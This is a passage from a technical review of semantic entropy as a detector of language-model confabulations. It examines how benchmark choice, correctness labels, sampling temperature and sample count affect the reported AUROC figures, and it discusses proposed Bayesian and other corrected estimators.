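Falcon's semantic entropy scores range from 0.665 to 0.831 across the five datasets, too wide a gap to attribute to chance. Which datasets are hard for the method also depends on the model, since SVAMP is Llama's best dataset and one of Falcon's worst. The Falcon scores have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a score of 0.67 on a sixth dataset of the same kind would not be unusual. It could look like a collapse next to the published average of 0.790, but the original datasets already vary that much. Semantic entropy's mean lead over plain entropy is only 0.05 for Falcon and 0.03 for Llama, which fits the idea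 that clustering matters less when answers are brief.

The AUROC scores on BioASQ may be inflated. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), it is the only one of the four datasets in that study with many yes-no questions, which can inflate the AUROC if the model gets them right more often than open questions. A weak model might easily do so by guessing. Raveendran and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Falcon, a classifier trained on correctness labels scored 0.829 on BioASQ, level with semantic entropy, but no more than 0.719 on any other dataset. Errors on BioASQ were evidently easier to predict, though the scores don't show that question type was the reason. Leaving out BioASQ lowers semantic entropy's overall mean only slightly, from 0.740 to 0.718 for Falcon and from 0.815 to 0.806 for Llama.

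### The supervised classifier and the claim to generalize

Farquhar and colleagues base their claim about new tasks partly on a comparison with a supervised classifier, which they call embedding regression. It takes the language model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts its next token, and uses logistic regression to predict whether the model answered correctly. They tested the classifier after training it on questions from the same dataset as the test questions. They also trained it on each of the four other datasets separately and averaged the results, so a classifier tested on biology might have learned from trivia or arithmetic. It did worse when trained on other datasets, and semantic entropy beat it in both settings.

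*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which inspired the baseline, had already reported the same weakness. A classifier trained only on TriviaQA was often poorly calibrated on other datasets, mostly because its confidence was too low. *Semantic Entropy Probes* suggests this may happen because a classifier learns to recognize subjects in which the model does well or badly, which doesn't help with questions on other subjects.

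Semantic entropy has no training set, so its AUROC on BioASQ is the same whether the rival classifier was trained on BioASQ or on SVAMP. This test therefore could not show semantic entropy failing to generalize. When Farquhar and colleagues write that their method "robustly generalizes to new tasks", they mean that it did well on average across the five datasets without labelled examples from any of them.

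Plain entropy also generalizes in the sense that it needs no labels, and its average was 0.691. Needing no labels doesn't guarantee that the spread of answers will correlate with errors on new data. The evidence for that correlation is performance on five datasets, however many answers each contributed.

The classifier was also a fairly weak baseline. It was trained on 400 questions per dataset, while the hidden state of even the smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 numbers, so it could easily overfit. A poorly trained classifier might do worse than semantic entropy whatever the mix of errors, which weakens another of Farquhar and colleagues' inferences. They reason that the classifier can detect consistent errors as well as confabulations, so if it still does worse than semantic entropy, confabulations must be a principal category of error.

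### What the 2024 design varied and what it held fixed

The tests covered subjects from protein functions to school arithmetic, and models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed about level across these sizes. This is reassuring because Kuhn and colleagues had seen AUROC rise with larger OPT models, which raised the possibility that semantic entropy needs a large model to work. P(True) seemed to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

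Most other conditions stayed the same, and each of the 30 combinations used one prompt, one target length and one set of sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues remark that the method did not seem particularly sensitive to sampling details, although the 2023 paper had found a clear best temperature. They also ran the same datasets with short phrases as answers, and did a small experiment on biographies with text longer than one sentence. The questions nearly all asked for a fact or a number, and came with one or a few acceptable answers that a marker could use to judge a response right or wrong.

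A "new task" in these tests was therefore a new subject in a familiar format. The results give some support for moving from trivia to one-sentence chemistry questions, but much less for moving to requests for advice with several defensible answers, because the sampled answers can then differ without any of them being wrong.

### How withholding the passages affected the errors

Farquhar and colleagues withheld the datasets' source passages partly to induce confabulations, though they presumably kept SVAMP's stories, since a word problem can't be solved without its numbers. They also chose the older version of SQuAD because a later version added unanswerable questions, which in their view were designed to induce mistakes but don't cause confabulations in practice.

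Both choices make sense in a study of confabulation. A model that lacks a fact but must answer anyway will often guess, and its guesses tend to change from sample to sample. But a design that adds arbitrary errors and leaves out other kinds probably raises the overall AUROC. It is therefore doubtful that the 0.790 figure applies to systems that look up documents before answering, because those documents usually contain the missing fact.

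In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, giving Llama 2 7B the TriviaQA passages raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Errors fell from 74 to 22 per hundred questions, which suggests that about 70% of the original errors were due to missing information. Some of these may not have been confabulations, since a passage can also correct a false answer that the model would have repeated every time.

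The experiment is close to the direct test of the uncertainty interpretation described earlier. Semantic entropy fell, as that interpretation predicts, and question type cannot explain the fall because the questions were the same. Some of the fall may have come from more consistent wording. A model that copies a name from a passage will write it the same way each time, so the entailment model has fewer chances to mistakenly put matching answers in separate clusters.

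We cannot tell from a lower average whether semantic entropy still ranks the remaining errors above the correct answers. If its AUROC were 0.85 on the errors that a passage removes and 0.60 on those that remain, then with the TriviaQA proportions the overall AUROC would be 0.78 without passages and 0.60 with them, assuming the scores of the correct answers did not change.

The nearest real evidence comes from CoQA, where Kuhn and colleagues supplied the passages and still got 0.77. Consistent errors were common there, too. Wrong answers had 1.77 clusters on average, which is possible only if at least 23% of them had all ten samples in a single cluster. Discrete semantic entropy would give each of those errors a score of zero. The 2023 estimator also used token probabilities, which may explain why it reached 0.77 when a simple cluster count reached 0.66. But CoQA's questions and answers also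 differ from TriviaQA's, so the gap between 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA doesn't measure the effect of the passages alone.

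## Scoring the same benchmarks again with better labels

An AUROC depends on the correctness labels as much as on the uncertainty score. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. They found that 61 used automatic labels, and that only 14 of those 61 compared the labels with human judgments.

Two studies from 2025 scored familiar datasets such as TriviaQA and NQ-Open with different kinds of labels. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores the same, so any change in AUROC came from the labels.

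### How word overlap becomes a verdict

ROUGE is a family of word-overlap measures that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for assessing summaries. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has L words, the answer n and the reference r, then precision is L/n, recall is L/r, and the usual combination of the two is

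$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{n + r}.$$

Researchers pick a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and count answers that reach it as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer being marked wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". Only one of the reply's twelve words matches, so F1 is 2/13 = 0.15 and the answer counts as wrong. A wrong answer can also count as correct. If a model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes", F1 is 0.5, which passes a threshold of 0.3.

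When the reference is a single word and an n-word answer contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer is therefore marked correct only if it has at most five words, and at 0.1 the limit is about nineteen. Most reference answers in the usual datasets have only one or two words, as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. For a model that tends to write full sentences, a ROUGE label therefore partly measures how short the answer is.

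Using recall alone avoids this problem, since extra words do not lower recall. But a model could then pass by listing several guesses, as long as one of them is right.

### How an error shared by the label and the score changes AUROC

Random labeling mistakes pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5, as the formula for bad labels showed earlier. Mistakes that depend on answer length can push a method's AUROC away from 0.5 if its uncertainty score also depends on length.

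In a hypothetical example, a model answers eight questions that have one-word reference answers. Four answers are correct, with lengths of 2, 4, 12 and 14 words, and four are wrong, with the same lengths. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so using it as the uncertainty score gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the answers are labeled by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, the correct answers of 12 and 14 words fail, which leaves two answers labeled correct and six labeled wrong. Of the twelve pairs of one answer labeled correct and one labeled wrong, length orders nine correctly and ties on two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 10/12 = 0.83.

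Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analyze this effect in general in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If label errors are independent of the uncertainty score among truly correct answers and among truly incorrect ones, the ranking of methods should stay the same as long as the labels are right often enough. If something affects both the score and the label errors, AUROC can rise or fall by different amounts for different methods. Their main example is length, but they also suggest rare words, which could raise a model's uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference.

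Semantic entropy can depend on answer length in at least two ways. Length can affect the answers' probabilities, although Farquhar and colleagues corrected for this. Longer answers also contain more details on which the entailment model can split a cluster, which correcting the probabilities can't prevent.

### Replacing ROUGE with a judging model

Janiak and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They used the same number of samples and the same temperatures as the *Nature* study, but asked for answers "as briefly as possible". They labeled each answer twice, by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and by GPT-4o mini, which compared it with the reference. With no worked examples in the prompt, semantic entropy had these AUROCs:

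| Dataset | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.784 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.726 | 0.707 |
| Mean | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Semantic entropy's average score on Llama hardly changed, but only because a fall on NQ-Open offset a rise on TriviaQA. On Mistral, its score fell on all three datasets. Across both models, it was still the most stable of the six re-scored detectors, although length-normalized entropy changed a little less on Mistral alone.

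The percentages in the paper make the drops look larger than they are. The abstract's largest figure, 45.9%, is for perplexity, a score based on the average probability of an answer's tokens, which went from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. This is a 31% drop from the starting value, but the paper divides by the lower, judge-based value. Semantic entropy's drop on the same questions is given as 14.7%, which is 12.8% when measured from the starting value. Another table in the paper divides by the ROUGE value, so the same drop in Mistral's average appears once as 9.7% and once as 8.9%.

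Mistral's wordy answers probably explain much of the fall in its AUROC. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge accepted 39.0%. The judge accepted at least a third of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong on NQ-Open, and at least half on TriviaQA. The two sets of labels came closer together when the prompt included five worked examples showing how short an answer should be. For Llama on NQ-Open, accuracy was then 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge. With these examples, switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered semantic entropy's average AUROC only from 0.750 to 0.732 for Mistral, and raised it from 0.742 to 0.773 for Llama. Across all twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the switch lowered semantic entropy's AUROC by an average of 0.01.

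To check the judge, three people labeled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. Janiak and colleagues wanted to study how ROUGE fails, so they chose the 200 answers around cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. At least one label must be wrong in every disagreement, so both look worse than they would on a random sample, and ROUGE looks much worse because it was usually the one that was wrong. The figures support using the judge over ROUGE, but they do not give either label's error rate on the whole dataset.

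### Answer length as a rival detector

If length affects the labels, it should predict them well. Janiak and colleagues tried three measures: the length of the graded answer, and the mean and standard deviation of the samples' lengths. The table gives their average AUROCs over the three datasets.

| Model and prompt | Label | Semantic entropy | Answer length | Mean length | Spread of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
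| Llama, no examples | ROUGE | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.711 |
| Llama, no examples | judge | 0.760 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| Llama, five examples | ROUGE | 0.742 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.755 |
| Llama, five examples | judge | 0.773 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| Mistral, no examples | ROUGE | 0.782 | 0.908 | 0.864 | 0.556 |
| Mistral, no examples | judge | 0.712 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.530 |
| Mistral, five examples | ROUGE | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.821 | 0.634 |
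| Mistral, five examples | judge | 0.732 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.610 |

Under ROUGE, at least one length measure beats semantic entropy in every setting. On Mistral without examples, answer length alone scores 0.908, but this is less impressive because the ROUGE label also depends on length. Under the judge, semantic entropy beats all three length measures in every setting, even though its score on Mistral is lower than under ROUGE.

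Semantic entropy beats the best length measure by 0.07 to 0.08 AUROC without examples, but by only about 0.02 with them. On two of the datasets, mean length ties with it or does slightly better. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of a single judge can add noise to an AUROC with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Some of that noise would affect both methods equally and cancel out, but a lead of 0.02 from one judge is still weak evidence that semantic entropy predicts errors better.

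Length predicts errors under the judge's labels because wrong answers really were longer on average. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model elaborates to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Refusals may also contribute, since the study counted them as errors and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a name or a date. Given five examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of the NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of its errors there. Refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because they accounted for only about 5% of Mistral's errors in the same test, where mean length still had an AUROC of 0.683.

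### Seven kinds of labels compared

Santilli and colleagues made a broader comparison, with eight uncertainty methods, seven kinds of labels and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD with its passages supplied, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Because they used the *Nature* study's prompt for sentence-length answers, their results bear more directly on that study than Janiak and colleagues' results do.

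The labels came from word overlap, similarity between numerical representations of the answer and the reference, or a language model's verdict. To test them, Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 randomly chosen answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Labels from the two language-model judges matched the human ratings best. These judges were Qwen2.5 72B with the *Nature* study's judging prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next when an answer counted as correct only if it contained every word of the reference in order. Results for the F1 version of ROUGE-L depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

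The ranking of the uncertainty methods depended on the label. Perplexity, trained probes and the probability of the whole answer changed rank the most. Answer length was competitive under word-overlap and similarity labels but ranked last under both judges. The three labels that agreed best with people gave more consistent rankings than the others.

Answer length did better in Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments. They averaged results over several judges and counted how often each of fourteen methods finished in the top three. Length-normalized semantic entropy did so most often, in 56% of cases, compared with 31% for answer length and 12.5% for semantic entropy without normalization. If semantic entropy worked mainly because long answers have low probabilities, normalizing for length should have made it worse, but the normalized version did much better. Length could still affect the score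 by changing how answers are clustered.

They also showed how much a researcher can improve a method's ranking by choosing the label. Picking the most favorable label for each method raised answer length's share of top-three finishes from 31% to 56% and uncorrected semantic entropy's from 12.5% to 33%.

### Judges against human labels

Judging models also make mistakes, and their instructions differ. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, instructed its judge to reject partly correct answers. With those labels, semantic entropy scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and scored higher than plain entropy in all six columns of results. On another dataset, plain entropy scored higher, with 0.85 to 0.88 against 0.82 to 0.84.

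Ilia and Aziz used human verdicts as the standard for whether an answer was correct. They compared seven uncertainty methods on four models' answers to 100 TriviaQA questions, 100 ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 100 unambiguous ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy ranked fourth on both TriviaQA and the ambiguous questions, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.68. Automatic labels that agreed well with people lowered these figures by an average of 0.03 and 0.09, making semantic entropy look worse than it was. Labels that agreed poorly with people raised them by 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 answers for each model and question set, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so only the largest of these shifts would matter much.

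Labeling errors could lower the scores of better methods more. Verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states when asked, had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA with human labels, at 0.92, but its AUROC was 0.11 lower with good automatic labels. Labels that are mostly accurate can still lower AUROC this much if their few mistakes fall on answers to which a method gave extreme scores. For semantic entropy on these TriviaQA answers, the mistakes of ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 largely cancelled out, which may help explain why semantic entropy was fairly stable in other studies. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether a judge reproduces the AUROCs that human labels give, as well as how often it agrees with people.

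### How far the criticism reaches the *Nature* study

The main *Nature* result, an average AUROC of 0.79, used GPT-4 rather than ROUGE to judge whether answers were correct. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that word overlap fails for sentence-length answers because a long answer and a short reference share too few words. They chose GPT-4 after comparing automatic labels with human judgment and finding GPT-4's the best. They used word overlap only in additional experiments with short phrases, where an answer counted as correct if its SQuAD F1 score was above 0.5. Janiak and colleagues cite the *Nature* study as a precedent for using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, but the study does not describe that rule.

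Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 results are more vulnerable to labeling errors because they used word overlap to judge whether answers were correct. However, their TriviaQA figure hardly changed when they varied the scoring rule, and word overlap is less misleading for short answers than for full sentences.

In the *Nature* study, the uncertainty score and the correctness labels could share a different error. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one language model both to calculate uncertainty and to judge correctness may inflate AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to cluster answers and GPT-4 to label them, two related models with similar tasks. If both treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings, the clustering would give a high semantic entropy and the judge would mark the full date wrong against a reference of "1998". AUROC would then count the high entropy as a correct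 prediction of an error, even though the answer was right. Nobody has shown that this happened often, and the human check of GPT-4's labels makes a large effect less likely, but the few wrong labels could still fall on the same answers that were clustered wrongly.

### What new labels leave unchanged

Switching from ROUGE to a judge lowered Mistral's AUROC on NQ-Open by 0.11, although the questions, samples and entropies were the same. If a judge-based AUROC on hospital questions were 0.73, the change in labels alone could explain the drop from the ROUGE-based 0.836, but a researcher might mistake it for a failure to generalize. Results on old and new data are comparable only if the labels are equally good on both.

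Re-scoring changes the correctness labels but not the entropy values, so it cannot settle what semantic entropy measures. Janiak and colleagues report correlations between semantic entropy and answer length of 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, so semantic entropy may be tracking a feature that accompanies errors only on these benchmarks. But if wrong answers are longer, any score that predicts errors will tend to correlate with length, even if it is not calculated from length.

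Comparing answers of similar length would help to separate these possibilities, but neither 2025 audit reports semantic entropy's AUROC for such groups. If the AUROC fell within them, the cause would still be unclear, since a model might write more because it is unsure. A more informative test would extract the bare final answer from each sample before clustering, as Pishehvar and colleagues did, and then score the new entropies against human labels. The extra words could no longer split a cluster, so if the AUROC did not fall, they could not explain semantic entropy's success.

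## Changing the sampling temperature and the number of samples

Unlike the labels, the temperature and the number of answers sampled for each question affect the entropies themselves. Kuhn and colleagues favoured ten answers at temperature 0.5, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 1, and Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, sampled five at 0.5. Their AUROCs could therefore differ even if the model, questions and labels were the same.

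### How temperature changes the distribution of answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token i a probability p_i. Sampling at temperature T raises these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together. If every answer is a single token, this formula also gives the new distribution of answers. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token in turn, so its effect on the distribution of meanings is harder to predict.

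Take two invented questions with one-token answers. On question A, the model is split evenly between two answers. On question B, it gives one answer with probability 0.8 and ten others with probability 0.02 each. With unlimited samples, their semantic entropies in nats would be:

| Temperature | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

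Question A's score is the same at every temperature because its answers remain equally likely. Question B's score depends almost entirely on the probability of its ten rare answers. The model looks more uncertain about A at a temperature of 0.5, but more uncertain about B at a temperature of 1. Because changing the temperature can reorder questions in this way, it can raise or lower AUROC.

Suppose the model's most probable answer to B is right and its most probable answer to A is wrong. Temperature 0.5 then ranks the two questions correctly, while temperature 1 ranks them incorrectly even though it reproduces the model's own probabilities. The temperature that best predicts errors therefore need not be the one that best describes the model's distribution. Keeling and Street's objection that a user can change the apparent confidence applies to both temperatures.

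### What the temperature sweeps found

Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature makes the sampled answers more diverse, so that they cover more of the possible meanings, but also less accurate. Semantic entropy's AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. Because the two datasets are rather different, the researchers suggested that this setting might generalize well.

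High temperatures also damage the clustering. At a temperature of 1.5 on CoQA, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the entailment model's judgments by hand and found only 61% correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Length-normalized entropy, which does not use clusters, did better than semantic entropy at this temperature. Switching to beam sampling, which concentrates on likely sequences, made the answers less varied and lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735.

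A later sweep points the other way. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo at four temperatures on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic entropy's AUROC was highest at the highest temperature on both. (One caption labels the SciQ results as TriviaQA, but the text and matching figures elsewhere in the paper identify them as SciQ.)

| Temperature | TriviaQA | SciQ |
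|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.548 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 | 0.773 |

These figures have standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06, so the small changes could be noise, but the rise on SciQ between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.4 is too large to be noise. Semantic entropy would look nearly useless on science questions if it were tested only at 0.3.

Farquhar and colleagues remarked that sampling details seemed to matter little. This fits these results if they tried only modest changes around temperature 1, since the AUROC rose by 0.02 between 0.7 and 1.0 on both datasets, but it would not hold for the whole temperature range.

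The best temperature differs between the two sweeps, but within each sweep it is the same for both datasets. The difference may therefore come more from the models than from the questions. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a model without instruction tuning, and their older estimator. Song and colleagues used a chat model and told it to return only a name, which leaves less room for the nonsense that OPT produced. If a chat model nearly always repeats the same answer to a question at a temperature of 0.3, most questions will score zero, and a higher temperature can then separate them.

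Results from Bakman and colleagues also hint that chat models need a higher temperature. At temperature 0.5, semantic entropy did better on the base version of Llama 2 7B than on its chat version, by 0.02 to 0.05 on all three of their datasets. But chat training can also change which questions a model gets wrong, so temperature may not explain the difference.

The effect of temperature varies between questions. Song and colleagues counted how often a question's uncertainty score was higher at a temperature of 1.4 than at 0.3. Semantic entropy was higher on only 26% of TriviaQA questions, but on 78% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

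Song and colleagues treat a rise with sampling temperature as a sign of a good uncertainty measure, and they criticize semantic entropy because its values cluster around a few points. Their criterion has the advantage of needing no correctness labels, but it is a doubtful test of whether a measure reflects the model's uncertainty, because raising the temperature leaves the model's weights unchanged.

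### What a small sample misses

Drawing fewer samples lowers the maximum discrete semantic entropy, which is ln N for N samples, from 2.30 nats with ten samples to 1.61 with five. It also reduces the number of possible scores, so more right and wrong answers get the same score. Two samples either agree or disagree, so they give a score of 0 or 0.69. Five samples allow seven different scores, and ten allow at most 42.

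The score is also too low on average. It treats each meaning's share of the sample as its probability, and because entropy is a concave function, random errors in the shares lower the average result. If meaning i has probability p_i, the variance of its share is p_i(1 − p_i)/N. A second-order expansion then gives the average shortfall for K meanings:

$$\text{shortfall} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{2p_i}\cdot\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N} = \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

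For a yes-no question the shortfall is about 0.05 nats with ten samples and 0.10 with five. For an open question with eleven possible meanings, the formula gives 0.50 and 1.00. Questions A and B have two and eleven meanings, so they can serve as examples. An exact calculation at temperature 1 gives these averages:

| | Question A (two meanings) | Question B (eleven meanings) |
|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 0.69 | 0.96 |
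| Average score with ten samples | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Average score with five samples | 0.58 | 0.47 |

With five samples, the formula gives an entropy estimate that is about a sixth too low for question A and half too low for question B. It overstates the loss for B because it works well only when the sample is large enough to contain each meaning several times. But it correctly shows that a small sample underestimates entropy much more for open questions with rare answers than for yes-no questions. Here the error is large enough to reverse the order of A and B.

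If the answers to every question in a dataset had the same number of possible meanings, with similar probabilities, the shortfall would be about the same for each question and would hardly change how the questions rank. The shortfall causes problems when a dataset mixes question types, or when someone compares scores from a subject with few possible answers with scores from one with many.

### Why a threshold may not survive a new budget

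Suppose a system samples ten answers per question and rejects any question whose semantic entropy is above 1.0. One question produces clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, so its entropy is 1.09 and the system rejects it. The operator then cuts the number of samples to five to save money, and the same question produces clusters of 3, 1 and 1. The most common answer still has 60% of the samples, but the entropy is now 0.95, so the system accepts the answer. A threshold of 1.7 would reject nothing, because five samples cannot produce an entropy that high.

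Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of samples. This gives the same maximum score for every N, but scores from different N are still not comparable. An 8–2 split among ten answers and a 4–1 split among five have the same proportions and the same entropy, 0.50, but after division the first scores 0.22 and the second 0.31. With a threshold of 0.25, the first would be accepted and the second rejected. Anyone who changes the number of samples therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

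### How many samples are enough

Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA with three sizes of OPT, found no significant gain beyond ten, and then used ten on TriviaQA too. CoQA is an easy test of how many samples are needed, because its answers come from a passage and even the questions the model got wrong averaged fewer than two distinct meanings across ten samples. A task with dozens of possible answers might need more samples.

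Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, studied the use of fewer samples per question. They generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions for every combination of three models and four datasets, which let them compare different numbers of samples on the same material. They used the same temperatures as the *Nature* study. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over the three models, for discrete semantic entropy and for their proposed Bayesian estimator.

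| Dataset | Discrete, 2 samples | Discrete, 5 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.646 | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.764 |
| SVAMP | 0.767 | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.874 |
| SQuAD | 0.627 | 0.727 | 0.689 | 0.738 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.749 |

Going from two samples to five raised the discrete score's AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10. If AUROC fell by that much on a new subject, it would look like a failure to generalize.

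The number of samples can also affect which method performs better. On Mistral Small, the largest of the three models, P(True) beat discrete semantic entropy on all four datasets when semantic entropy used two samples. With five samples, semantic entropy beat P(True) on all four, though some of the gaps were small.

Five samples can be too few to measure semantic entropy for computer code, where programs that behave the same way can form a cluster. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a programming problem that GPT-4o solved with a probability of only 0.07, while its most common wrong behaviour had a probability of 0.23. Because no behaviour was more common than that, the true entropy must be at least 1.58 nats. An estimate from five samples can be at most 1.61 nats, so it can hardly distinguish this problem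 from one on which the model's programs vary far more. Five samples would also include no correct program about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for thirty.

Drawing more samples takes more compute, especially with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Several groups have therefore tried to get better estimates from few samples.

### Bayesian estimation with an adaptive budget

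Ciosek and colleagues start with a belief about the probabilities of K possible meanings and update it with the number of times c_j that each meaning j appears. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities, with a prior strength α. The expected entropy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(1+K\alpha+N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1),$$

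where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Suppose that two samples agree and α is 1. Discrete semantic entropy is zero. The Bayesian estimate is 0.46 nats if two meanings are possible and 1.89 if ten are, because two samples say little about the other nine.

The method narrows such estimates with the model's own probabilities. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct answers already seen with that meaning. If both samples were the same string and the model gave that string a probability of 0.9, the entropy could not exceed 0.33 with two possible meanings or 0.54 with ten. Ciosek and colleagues call this step key to their results. It also lets them calculate a useful score from a single answer, since an answer with probability close to 1 leaves little probability for any other.

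K is not known in advance, so the method averages over a distribution of its possible values. It also varies the number of samples per question, drawing more answers until the variance of the entropy estimate is low enough. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the *Nature* method to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten.

To achieve this saving, Ciosek and colleagues first estimate the distribution of K from 200 questions in each dataset. If that takes all 100 answers to each question, the preparation requires 20,000 answers. The method saves about four answers per question, so it would take roughly 5,000 questions to make up for the preparation. This step also makes semantic entropy less attractive for new tasks, because a distribution of K learned from arithmetic problems could make the estimates inaccurate on medical questions.

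### Allowing for answers that never appeared

The standard version of semantic entropy rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) object that this discards information about answers that the sample missed. In their example, a model is asked which monarch's coronation William Walton wrote a march for. Four clusters of answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for unseen answers. If all four probabilities were half as large, 0.6 would be left. Rescaling gives both cases the same probabilities, and therefore the same semantic entropy of 1.07 nats.

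Their alternative uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. It works as follows:

1. Each observed cluster keeps its original probability.
2. The leftover probability goes to the set of all possible meanings, including one category for anything not yet seen.
3. A vague answer such as "queen elizabeth" counts as a set containing both Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth.
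4. To calculate the entropy, the method divides each set's weight equally among its members.

The two scenarios now score 1.27 and 1.52 nats, so the one with more unseen probability counts as more uncertain. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models on four datasets with five samples per question and reported a significant improvement over seven other methods.

The method was designed for short answers and may not carry over to long ones. Any particular full sentence has a tiny probability, so the sampled answers would leave nearly all the probability unaccounted for. This leftover probability belongs to unseen strings, many of which could be new wordings of a meaning already in the sample. Dividing it equally among the categories would make the score approach the logarithm of the number of categories, regardless of how the observed answers were distributed among them.

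### Estimating the number of meanings

McCabe and colleagues, who pointed out the underestimation, propose another correction that needs no token probabilities. They estimate how many meanings the model could produce, including those missing from the sample. A simple version uses the Good–Turing rule from statistics. If f of the N answers are alone in their clusters, the next answer has about an f/N chance of having a new meaning. Dividing the number of observed clusters by 1 − f/N gives a rough estimate of K, which can go into the formula for the shortfall.

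For the ten answers in clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, f is 2 and the estimate of K is 4/0.8 = 5. Adding the shortfall of 0.20 raises the score from 1.09 to 1.29. For the five answers in clusters of 3, 1 and 1, the estimate of K is also 5 and the score rises from 0.95 to 1.35. The scores for the two sample sizes are now nearly equal, and a single threshold would classify both the same way.

This correction fails at both extremes. If all the answers differ, f/N is 1 and the estimate of K is infinite. If they all agree, the estimate is one meaning and the score stays at zero, even when the model would have given a different answer on the next draw. When the most likely answer has a probability of 0.8, five samples will all give that answer about a third of the time.

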